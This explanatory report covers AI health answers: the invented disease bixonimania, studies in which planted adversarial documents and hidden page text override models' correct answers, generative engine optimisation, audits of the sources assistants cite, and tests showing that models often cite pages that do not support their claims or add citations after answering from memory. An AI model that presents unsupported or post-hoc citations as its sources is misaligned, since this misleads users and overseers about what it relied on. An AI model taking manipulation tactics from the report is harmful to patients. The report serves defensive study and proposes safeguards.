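Chatbots still presented bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays chatbot answers from April 2024 that the journal Nature reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according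 to NDTV.

Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. Hardly anyone but the team had written about bixonimania, so a search for it would have found few other pages. Multiplying relevance by a source prior would not have helped much, because nearly every matching page had the same origin. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

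She presents the case as a lesson about training data, but the timing suggests that at least some of the early answers came from live search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on April 26. Developers usually take longer than that to collect new text, train a model and release it. If live search was the source, a RAG system can pick up a planted page as soon as a search engine indexes it.

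The experiment had no control condition, so it can't show which signal mattered. Testing the same text without the university, or the blog posts alone, would have helped. The published accounts also don't state how often each chatbot repeated the claim.

Three dermatologists in India then cited the fake research in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made language models treat the disease as more credible, which is plausible, but she did not measure the effect. Until *Cureus* withdrew the paper on March 30, 2026, almost two years after the preprints appeared, a system that trusted peer-reviewed journals would have had a peer-reviewed source for the disease. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease,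 and records that the authors disagree with the decision.

Several chatbots corrected their answers after Nature published its account of the bixonimania hoax in April 2026, but this is weak evidence that newer models would spot a similar fake. Searches for the term now return articles about the hoax, and the preprint server has removed both papers, so a model no longer needs to judge the original sources.

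*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* ran a more informative test, asking 57 models to classify 200 microbes with newly invented names. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" 97.5% of the time and Grok 4 96%, while Llama 3.2 3B did so only 8% of the time. Good models can therefore recognise when they know nothing about a name. But nobody had planted papers about these microbes, whereas planted papers about bixonimania existed when chatbots got it wrong.

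### What planted documents do to health answers

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planted documents under controlled conditions. They took 49 questions from TREC's health collections, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each question came with web pages that TREC's assessors had labelled helpful or harmful. The researchers added adversarial documents, which a language model had written to look credible while misleading the reader.

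The researchers worded each question in three ways. The neutral version was the original question, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?", where the correct answer is yes. In the consistent version, the user assumed the right answer, saying that their doctor had recommended the drug and asking how it works. In the inconsistent version, the user had heard that the drug works but didn't believe it. For treatments that don't work, the researchers swapped the two templates, so the doctor's recommendation appeared in the inconsistent version.

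Six models answered each question with no document and with one document at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer agreed with the official one. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with the official answer on the neutral versions of the 27 general health questions.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
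| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% |
| AI rewrite of a harmful page | 60.7% | 55.9% | 58.5% |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| AI text modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| AI text written from scratch for the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

GPT-4.1 usually answered correctly without any documents, but one well-written false document overrode the correct answer almost every time. The newer GPT-5 did no better against the worst fakes. Some of the failures may have been neutral answers, since these would not match the official position either.

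AI rewrites of harmful pages did less damage than the originals. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewrites keep the originals' weaknesses, whereas text written from scratch can be more fluent and cover more of the topic.

The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 much better. When given the texts written from scratch, GPT-4.1 agreed with the official answer 19.2% of the time and GPT-5 did so 31.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models more carefully on pandemic misinformation. If so, good results on famous myths would be weak evidence that a model resists false claims about ginkgo.

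The user's wording mattered most when the model had no document. Without one, GPT-4.1's agreement on the general questions fell from 92.5% with the consistent wording to 66.7% with the inconsistent wording. A helpful page raised agreement with the inconsistent wording to 93.0%. The researchers report that consistent wording always did best and inconsistent wording worst, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with helpful pages about COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 86.0% on the consistent wording and 95.8% on the inconsistent wording.

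### How much does one good document help?

The researchers next gave GPT-4.1 one helpful page and one misleading document. The figures below are for the consistent wording of the general health questions.

| Misleading document | On its own | Helpful page first | Helpful page second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text modelled on harmful pages | 7.4% | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| AI text written from scratch | 1.7% | 39.1% | 45.0% |

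One good page helped a lot, and its position made little difference. But GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% on these questions with no documents, and it was far less accurate when a search returned one good page and one of the worst fakes. The study's abstract says helpful evidence can preserve robustness, which is too optimistic for this case.

The proportion of helpful to adversarial passages mattered more. With eight helpful passages and two adversarial ones, GPT-4.1 often scored 100%. With two helpful passages and eight written from scratch to support the wrong answer, it scored about 4% on the general questions with consistent wording. Each question supplied only one set of passages, so a single question could change these scores by about four percentage points.

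In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages from all the documents. About 94% of its choices for the general questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 scored 13.0% on the neutral wording. The test exaggerates the danger on the open web, because the researchers had made six adversarial documents for every helpful one. Adversarial texts made up about 77% of the collection before reranking, though the reranker did not reduce that share.

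These experiments varied the documents' content but not their publishers. Credibility signals might have helped the model choose between two conflicting pages, unless the author of the fake page had copied those signals too.

### Optimising pages for AI answers

Publishers can try to influence AI answers through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing a page so that AI systems will cite it or use more of it, much as search engine optimisation aims for a higher place in a list of links. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and graded the evidence for the main tactics.

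| Tactic | Evidence that it works | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the user's question directly | Strong in controlled tests | The question has a clear purpose |
| Appearing early among the retrieved passages | Strong | The search step has already found the page |
| Adding figures, definitions or comparisons | Moderate | They suit the question |
| Recent dates and explicit prices | Moderate | The question is about news or shopping |
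| Headings, tables and other structure | Moderate but mixed | Effects differ between search and citation |
| Smoother or simpler writing | Weak to moderate | Varies by subject and system |
| An authoritative tone | Weak | Results are unstable |
| Repeating keywords | None, or harmful | Several tests agree |

The best-known claim about GEO, that it raises visibility by up to 40%, comes from the paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues that named the field. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Their main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight on words near the beginning. An unchanged page averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Statistics raised it to 25.2% and references to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

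These gains apply only to pages that the search step has found. Because the five pages' shares add up to 100%, one page's share can rise only if another's falls. When the fifth-ranked page added references, its share rose by 115%, but the first-ranked page's share fell by 30% when it did the same.

The result for references can be consistent with that of Wan and colleagues, who found that references did not make a page more persuasive. They measured which side the answer took, while Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer the model attributed to a page. A model could quote the seller's statistics at length and still conclude that ginkgo doesn't work.

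Later tests found less benefit from general rewriting methods. C-SEO Bench, by Puerto and colleagues, tested such methods across several subjects and found a significant benefit in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject. None of the three involved answering questions. As one would expect, the gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the same method.

A rewrite that makes a page more likely to be cited once the search step finds it can also make the page harder to find. Kim and colleagues tested whole systems, including the search step, on 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited overall.

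Evidence that GEO brings visitors is even weaker. On one website whose owners had optimised some pages, total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for that trend, the researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82. Their placebo test gave a p-value of 0.16, so the increase could reasonably be due to chance. Martinez concludes that no technique in the reviewed studies has shown a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether search systems find a page.

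Deliberate attacks can have larger effects than ordinary rewriting. In experiments, Nestaas and colleagues planted text on web pages and increased how often an AI search system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, and companies have since changed their products, so these results don't show how often such attacks succeed today.

### When optimisation improves a page

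Publishers can fairly reply that some of these changes are good for readers. The national health service's ginkgo page has two sentences on the subject and no references. If its editors added a section headed "Does ginkgo help tinnitus?" with a link to the Cochrane review, a search system would find the page more easily and readers could check the advice. It would be perverse to discourage such changes because they also bring more citations.

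Rewarding references can raise the quality of health pages, as long as the reward depends on whether the references support the text. Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require the statistics and references in their rewrites to be true. Under a reward like theirs, an invented figure could do as well as a real one and would take less work to produce.

Martinez proposes four conditions for honest optimisation. The facts and their qualifications must stay true, any evidence must be verifiable, the page must contain no hidden instructions to the model, and the publisher must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. The health service's new section would meet all four conditions, but the seller's page would fail because it promises relief.

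Software can look for hidden instructions, but checking the condition about facts requires knowledge of the medical evidence, as do the hardest items on the health checklists.

Optimisation also costs money. A supplement company, or one of the private clinics that chatbots sometimes cite, can pay someone to rewrite every page and track the results, while a patients' charity may have only one part-time editor. Even if every change is honest, the attention may go to the organisations that can afford the work.

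### Making signals harder to fake

One defence is to give less weight to signals a publisher can type onto its own page and more to signals someone else controls. A system could confirm a reviewer's licence in a professional register and ask the reviewer whether they had approved the page. This check would be almost no burden for an honest publisher, but the seller would have to find a real pharmacist willing to risk their licence. In the earlier formula, the check raises both c, the cost of the fake, and the chance of getting caught.

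Such checks work only while someone maintains them. A website can still display the HONcode seal years after the scheme closed. Penalties also have to come soon enough to deter people. The *Cureus* paper eventually lost its standing, but a seller who expected two years of extra sales before that happened might still have considered it worthwhile.

Credential checks can also exclude honest publishers, such as a clinician in a country without a searchable register. A system should therefore penalize a credential only if it turns out to be false.

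Developers can also try to detect manipulation in the text itself. In one benchmark that Martinez reviewed, simple tests caught most adversarial attacks, but some ordinary-looking rewrites passed both a word filter and a check for unnatural text. Stricter filters, however, may penalise small publishers that describe their products honestly.

### Checking independence

Agreement among pages is stronger evidence when their claims come from independent sources. Suppose the odds that a treatment works are 1 to 10 before a search, and that a page recommending it is three times as likely to appear if it does work. Five independent pages multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising them to about 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all five pages copied one press release, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability is 23%.

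A system that traced claims back to their origin would have counted the bixonimania blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* citation as one source. The citation was easy to follow, but the blog posts were harder to link to the preprints if they shared only the invented name. Software can find shared wording, shared references and sites with the same owner. AI makes it easy to vary the wording, so references and ownership will probably matter more.

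A method called GRADA compares documents with one another when ranking them. Martinez reports that it reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. CrEst struggles when most of the retrieved documents are fakes, and any other method that treats agreement as a good sign probably will too.

### Source diversity

A system can limit how many passages come from one publisher. This seems worthwhile because, in sets of ten passages, GPT-4.1 coped well with two adversarial passages and very badly with eight. A limit of two passages per publisher would keep a single seller to at most a fifth of such a set.

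The limit does little against someone who runs five websites, since those could fill all ten places. It therefore has to apply to each origin rather than each domain name, so it works only as well as the independence check. Diversity can also lower quality. If a health service, Cochrane and a national treatment guideline already answer the ginkgo question, adding a seller and a forum for variety makes the answer worse. It would be more sensible to diversify only among sources that have passed some test of credibility.

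### Abstaining when the evidence is thin

The remaining defence is to let the system say it can't tell. For bixonimania, a good answer in 2024 would have been that the only descriptions came from blog posts and preprints by one group, and that no established medical reference listed the condition. That answer would have been true even if the model had missed every joke in the papers.

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer a system should be before it answers. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 5/6, or about 83%. In the example with five pages, independent agreement would justify recommending the treatment. If the pages are copies, there is a 23% chance that the treatment works and a 77% chance that it doesn't, so neither answer meets the threshold.

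In the experiment with conflicting tables, models rarely abstained even when they had the option. The strongest models did much better in the microbe test, where the prompt also allowed them to decline. Developers could give a health assistant the same option and test it by inventing diseases and planting a few pages about them.

A real but very rare disease may also have only two or three papers, all from one hospital, and a system that strictly abstains when evidence is this limited would give no answer to patients who have it. The system could instead describe those papers and make clear how little evidence there is.

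A dishonest publisher could also exploit abstention. If conflicting pages are enough to make a system decline to answer, a ginkgo seller could publish a handful of pages disputing the risk of taking it with blood thinners, and the system might replace a clear warning with "the evidence is mixed". The system should therefore abstain only when credible, independent sources disagree or are missing.

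## What do audits of deployed assistants find about their health sources?

Experiments with planted documents show how a model can go wrong, but they don't measure how often people encounter poor sources in the assistants they use. To measure this, several teams have asked deployed assistants questions and counted the sources in the answers. One audit found that about a third of the citations went to reliable sources, while another found that about nine tenths did. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the auditors count as reliable.

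### How an outside audit works

An auditor doesn't need access to a company's internal systems. The usual steps are:

1. Choose questions, for example from search logs or fact-checking articles.
2. Collect the answers, preferably through the website the public uses, because the version for developers can behave differently. A new account keeps earlier conversations from affecting the results.
3. Extract the web addresses that each answer cites.
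4. Classify each address, usually by its domain, as a hospital, a government body, a shop and so on.
5. Compare the totals with ordinary search results for the same questions.

The last step helps show whether an assistant chooses poor sources or good ones are scarce. If most pages about ginkgo and tinnitus came from sellers, an assistant that cited sellers half the time might be doing better than the search results. Of the audits below, only the two that examined Google's search pages make this comparison.

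### Google's AI Overviews

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, searched Google for 1,508 English questions about baby care and pregnancy from a New York address on April 8 and 9, 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them. A featured snippet, a box with a passage from a single web page, appeared for about a third.

The researchers first sorted the sources by subject with FortiGuard, a commercial database of websites. FortiGuard's health category includes both hospitals and commercial media, so two of the researchers also rated 144 of the most frequently listed domains by hand. They gave high ratings to government health bodies, hospitals, medical associations and journals, medium ratings to commercial health media, non-profits and Wikipedia, and low ratings to online shops and social media.

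| Sources | AI Overviews | Featured snippets | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness sites | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Business or shopping sites | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Low credibility (rated domains only) | 17% | 9% | 35% |

By these measures, AI Overviews had better sources than the ordinary links, 12% of which went to Reddit. But low- and medium-credibility sources made up nearly half of the rated citations in AI Overviews. Healthline, a commercial publisher, received about 9% of all AI Overview citations, more than Britain's National Health Service (7%) or the Mayo Clinic (6%).

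The sources also varied with the type of question. Questions beginning with "when" led to the most business and shopping sites, and questions beginning with "why" led to almost none. An auditor could therefore change the overall result by changing the mix of questions.

In the largest audit, SE Ranking ran 50,807 health searches in German from Berlin in December 2025 and collected 465,823 citations (Deda, 2026, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*). The company sells search-marketing tools, including one that tracks which sources AI Overviews cite, and recommends them alongside the results, so it has a commercial interest in making publishers worry about AI answers.

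YouTube received 4.43% of the citations, more than any other site. Next came the public broadcaster NDR with 3.04% and MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, with 2.08%. Deda writes that AI Overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as NetDoktor, a large German health portal, but the report's counts give a ratio of about 2.7. Only 34% of all citations went to the types of organisation that SE Ranking classed as more reliable.

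The Guardian's *Google AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any medical site* (2026) reports Google's reply that AI Overviews aim to show high-quality content in any format, that health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, and that results from German searches can't be extrapolated to other regions. Google has an interest in the question because it owns YouTube. SE Ranking's data partly support Google's defence, since 24 of the 25 most-cited videos came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels. But those 25 videos account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the rest could be much worse.

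The two audits also disagree about whether AI Overviews favour YouTube. SE Ranking found that YouTube was the most cited site in AI Overviews but ranked 11th among ordinary results. In Hu and colleagues' data, YouTube received about 0.9% of AI Overview citations and 2.4% of ordinary links. The audits differ in language, country, subject and date, any of which could explain the disagreement. SE Ranking also left out videos that Google displays in special boxes, which makes YouTube look rarer in ordinary search than it is.

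### What chatbots cite

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 of them about health (for example, that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack). They put each claim to the assistants in English in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who already believed it. They rated the sources using Media Bias/Fact Check, and also counted government sites and research publications as credible.

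| Assistant | Credible health sources | Non-credible health sources | Sources per chat, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 91.8% | 0.7% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 90.3% | 0.0% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 1.3% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.9% | 20 |

The remaining sources had mixed ratings, which is how the researchers classed social media.

These percentages exclude unrated domains. If an answer cites six credible sites, one mixed site and three unrated sites, its credible share is 6/7, or 86%, although only 60% of its sources are known to be credible. Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on news and media organisations, so small health sites are probably common among the unrated domains. Qwen Chat cited the highest proportion of unrated sources, so its score is especially hard to interpret.

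The choice of claims probably helped the assistants too, because fact-checkers had already written about every one. Fact-checking sites supplied 16% to 35% of each assistant's citations across all topics. Someone who asks whether ginkgo helps tinnitus may find no fact-checking article.

GPT-5 switched to a slower reasoning mode by itself in only 58 of 600 chats across all topics. When it did, 95% of the rated health sources were credible, compared with 75% in the other chats. Because the system decided when to switch, the difference may come from the questions rather than the reasoning.

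In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary questions, drawing 100 at random from a collection based on search engine suggestions. They put these to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on January 11, 2026, and asked for links each time. Of the 615 sources they could open, 75.7% came from what they call established institutions. This group includes Wikipedia (10.7% of the citations) and news media (0.8%). The rest of the group accounts for 64% of the citations.

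Most of the pages lacked the features listed in health checklists. About 65% named no author, 61% had no references and 70% did not mention a medical review. Commercial health portals mentioned a medical review on 71% of their pages, medical institutions on 50% and government bodies on 13%. This fits the surveys in which companies scored higher than hospitals on the JAMA benchmarks.

Many private clinics sell stem cell treatments. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" According to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), they ran 540 queries, using locations in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% went to businesses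 that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit treatment providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Questions that name a treatment are likely to match the pages of clinics that offer it, just as the earlier question about ginkgo matched the seller's page. The overall figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for health questions in general. But the wide range across chatbots suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce links to treatment providers, since all six were asked about the same subject and one almost never linked to a provider.

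The study also found that about 17% of the for-profit links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics published pages on stem cells only to appear in related searches.

### Pages written by AI

In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos checked whether a language model had written the pages that assistants cited. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions, 257 of them about health, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. Software could extract the text of 73% of them. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of those readable pages as AI-generated.

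Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated pages, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The researchers tested Microsoft's general assistant, not Copilot Health, for which Microsoft's clinicians vet organisations. Of the three subjects, health had the highest share, at about 16.3%, ahead of the environment and politics. The figure is approximate because the counts for the three subjects add up to more than the total number of AI-generated pages, presumably because some pages appeared in more than one assistant's answers.

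The true share may be higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. Jacques and colleagues used a different detector, Originality.ai, which flagged 22.6% of the 305 ChatGPT sources it could classify, about three times Pangram's figure for ChatGPT. The detectors may not explain the whole gap, because the questions and dates also differed.

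An AI-generated page can be accurate, for example if a hospital has a model draft it and a doctor correct it. A more direct concern than AI authorship is that several such pages may repeat the same model's mistake and look like independent confirmation.

Most of the AI-generated pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited domains supplied 2.9% of them, and 59% of all domains in the audit appeared once. Auditors who rate only the most popular domains, as Hu and colleagues did, could therefore miss many of the pages that most need checking.

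### How classification changes the result

Auditors usually classify a domain because they can't read hundreds of thousands of pages. But the same page can count as a good source in one audit and a poor one in another, as their category definitions imply:

| Page | Hu and colleagues | Deda | Jacques and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Medium credibility | Less reliable | Established institution |
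| Private clinic's page | High or medium credibility | More reliable | Not an established institution |
| Online pharmacy's page | Low credibility | More reliable | Not an established institution |

Private clinics are the hardest sources to rate. SE Ranking counts specialised clinics among the more reliable sources, while the Simon Fraser researchers warn about clinics that sell unproven treatments. A link to a stem cell clinic could therefore raise an assistant's score in SE Ranking's audit and lower it in the Simon Fraser audit.

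SE Ranking would class a heart surgeon's lecture on a hospital's YouTube channel and an influencer's video about detox teas as equally unreliable, because both are on YouTube. Classifying by channel would separate them, but someone would have to look up the owner of every channel.

Domain names can also mislead, because anyone can register a .org address, including the ginkgo seller. Databases also classify some sites oddly. FortiGuard put utswmed.org, which belongs to a medical centre in Texas, under information technology, and NHS Inform, Scotland's public health information service, under business.

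The NHS Inform error is large enough to affect one of Hu and colleagues' conclusions. They found that featured snippets came from business and shopping sites significantly more often than ordinary links did (12.0% compared with 7.9%). NHS Inform supplied about 15 of the 59 snippets in those categories. Moving it out of the business category changes the figures to about 9.0% and 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

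SE Ranking's headline figure for official sources has a similar weakness. Deda reports that German government institutions received 0.39% of citations, or about 1,800. But gesundheitsinformation.de, which Deda describes as the government's official health portal, received 6.4% of the citations that went to the ten most-cited domains. That is about 5,800 citations, or 1.25% of the total, which is more than the share reported for all government institutions, so the portal must be counted in another category. Including it would roughly double the combined government and academic share, from 1.2% to 2.5%.

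Allaham and Diakopoulos classified PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical papers, as a government site because a US agency runs it. Of the citations to the 25 most-cited domains in their study, 33% went to government sites and about 15% to research sites and publishers. Counting PubMed Central as a research site would change these figures to about 19% and 28%. Some of the assistants' apparent reliance on official sources is therefore reliance on research papers.

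### Where the audits agree

The audits' results can't be averaged, but some findings recur. The assistants often cite recognised medical and research organisations. They also cite many commercial sources, particularly when people ask about something businesses sell. In Vykopal and colleagues' audit, health sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers clearly unreliable made up no more than 1.3% of any assistant's rated sources. For health questions, commercial sources may therefore be a more common problem than notorious misinformation sites.

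Government bodies supplied a minority of citations in every audit that counted them separately, from under 1% in SE Ranking's to 19% in Jacques and colleagues'. These shares depend on how each audit classified its sources, but correcting the errors above would not give official sources a majority.

Assistants also differ, and their ranking depends on the audit. ChatGPT's models had the lowest shares of credible health sources in Vykopal and colleagues' test, but ChatGPT cited the lowest share of AI-generated pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. A developer could do well on one measure while neglecting the other. The models have changed since these audits, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now several versions old.

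### What citation counts cannot show

An assistant can use official sources and still give wrong answers. In September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources." If it keeps that promise, it would score nearly perfectly in an audit that classified the domains of its sources. But Gounder (2026), a physician, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for CBS News, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some things wrong. Thirty-seven questions are too few to estimate its error rate precisely.

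Citation counts also leave out the pages that the system retrieved but did not cite, so an outside auditor can't tell whether the assistant favoured a type of source. Suppose one fifth of an assistant's citations go to private clinics. If clinics made up two fifths of the retrieved pages, the assistant cited them less often than their share of the results, and the search step needs most of the work. If they made up one tenth, the assistant favoured them, and changing the model or its instructions might help more.

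Ordinary search results are only a rough substitute for the missing list. In SE Ranking's audit, 36% of the pages that AI Overviews cited were in Google's top ten results for the same search, and 26% were not in the top 100. This may be partly because Google runs several related searches for one question. For example, a page outside the top 100 for "ginkgo tinnitus" could rank first for "ginkgo side effects".

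Google also hides some answers after generating them. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of search pages but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. An audit of visible answers therefore measures Google's filters as well as its choice of sources.

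The average share of poor sources can understate how many users see one. Across all topics, about 2% of the rated sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited were non-credible, but 14% to 15% of their chats included at least one disinformation source. Answers with many links have more chances to include a bad one. Counting sources also gives every link equal weight, even though some accompany a dose and others a definition. It can't show whether the cited page supports the sentence or influenced it.

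Finally, citations change from one run to the next. Martinez describes a study by Schulte and colleagues that followed four AI search systems for 45 days. It measured the overlap between two sets of sources as

overlap = sources in both sets / sources in either set

The overlap in cited sources from day to day was about 0.34 to 0.42, and repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar values. Two answers that cite ten sources each have an overlap of 0.33 if they share five. Schulte and colleagues suggest asking each question seven or eight times as a starting point, but their questions were all Swiss and may not be typical.

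Companies also change their products deliberately. Google removed some health-related AI Overviews after The Guardian found misleading medical summaries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov stopped answering certain political questions within about two days of its launch. Averaging over SE Ranking's 50,807 searches largely removes random variation, but a product change can quickly make the average out of date.

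## How can an overseer tell which sources a model relied on?

A model usually writes its citations along with the rest of its answer and can get them wrong, but auditors who count cited domains take them at face value. To find out whether an answer about ginkgo came from the national health service page it cites, an overseer has to check both support (whether the page states or implies the claim) and reliance (whether the answer would change without the page). The overseer can check support using only the answer and the cited pages, but testing reliance usually requires running the model again with different documents.

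### Does the cited page support the statement?

A support check splits an answer into single statements, opens the pages cited for each one, and has a person or a language model judge whether the pages support it. Kevin Wu and colleagues automated this for medical answers with a tool called SourceCheckup, described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their cited sources, as judged by the tool's language model. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that the problem extended to models with retrieval. The figure counts whole responses, so a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each of ten statements independently had a 95% chance of support, about 40% of responses would still fail.

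Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked individual statements in Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. A program called HallOumi compared the statements in each overview with the pages cited for them. Of 24,060 statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without any citation. HallOumi could judge 12,175 of the cited statements and found support for 47.1% of them. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

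HallOumi was stricter than people who judged a sample of the same statements. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of statements supported by their cited pages from 47% to 56.7%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 69%. The researchers left out 2,618 statements because a cited page would not load and the other cited pages did not support the claim. The uncorrected rate would be 39% if none of those statements had support and 56% if all of them did.

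The share of claims found to lack support depends heavily on the questions asked and the model judging the answers. Martinez describes an audit of trending searches in which about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the audit used much simpler questions and a different model to judge the answers.

Research papers are no easier to cite correctly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical sources. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model cited the wrong paper, although a second judge put this figure at 10.6%.

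When a citation only partly supports a claim, the fault can lie more in the citation than in the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 clinical questions. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A language model judged whether each quotation alone supported the whole claim, then searched the sections the answering model had read for any missing evidence. The table shows percentages of each model's claims.

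| Model | Had an exact quotation | Quotation fully supported the claim | Full support after searching the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start, so a reader who saw only the quotation could not check the timing. An overseer should record what the judge was allowed to read, because the same answers can score 37% or 85% depending on it.

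Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians. The grades were unrelated to the share of supported statements, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation is that Google's model writes much of the answer from memory, but the researchers could not test this from outside the company.

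### Citations that come after the answer

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this problem post-rationalisation, meaning that the model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. They call a citation faithful only if the search step retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to write that statement. Some systems can't meet this standard because they write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards.

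The researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG, on general-knowledge questions. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The added phrase contained no useful information, so a citation to the altered document suggested that the model was only matching words. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

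The abstract's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model could also have taken the answer from the original document and then cited both.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question with a document that contained the answer and again with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts. In this model, at least, the decision to cite may run alongside the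 process that produces the answer and depend on something as simple as a matching name.

### Changing a fact

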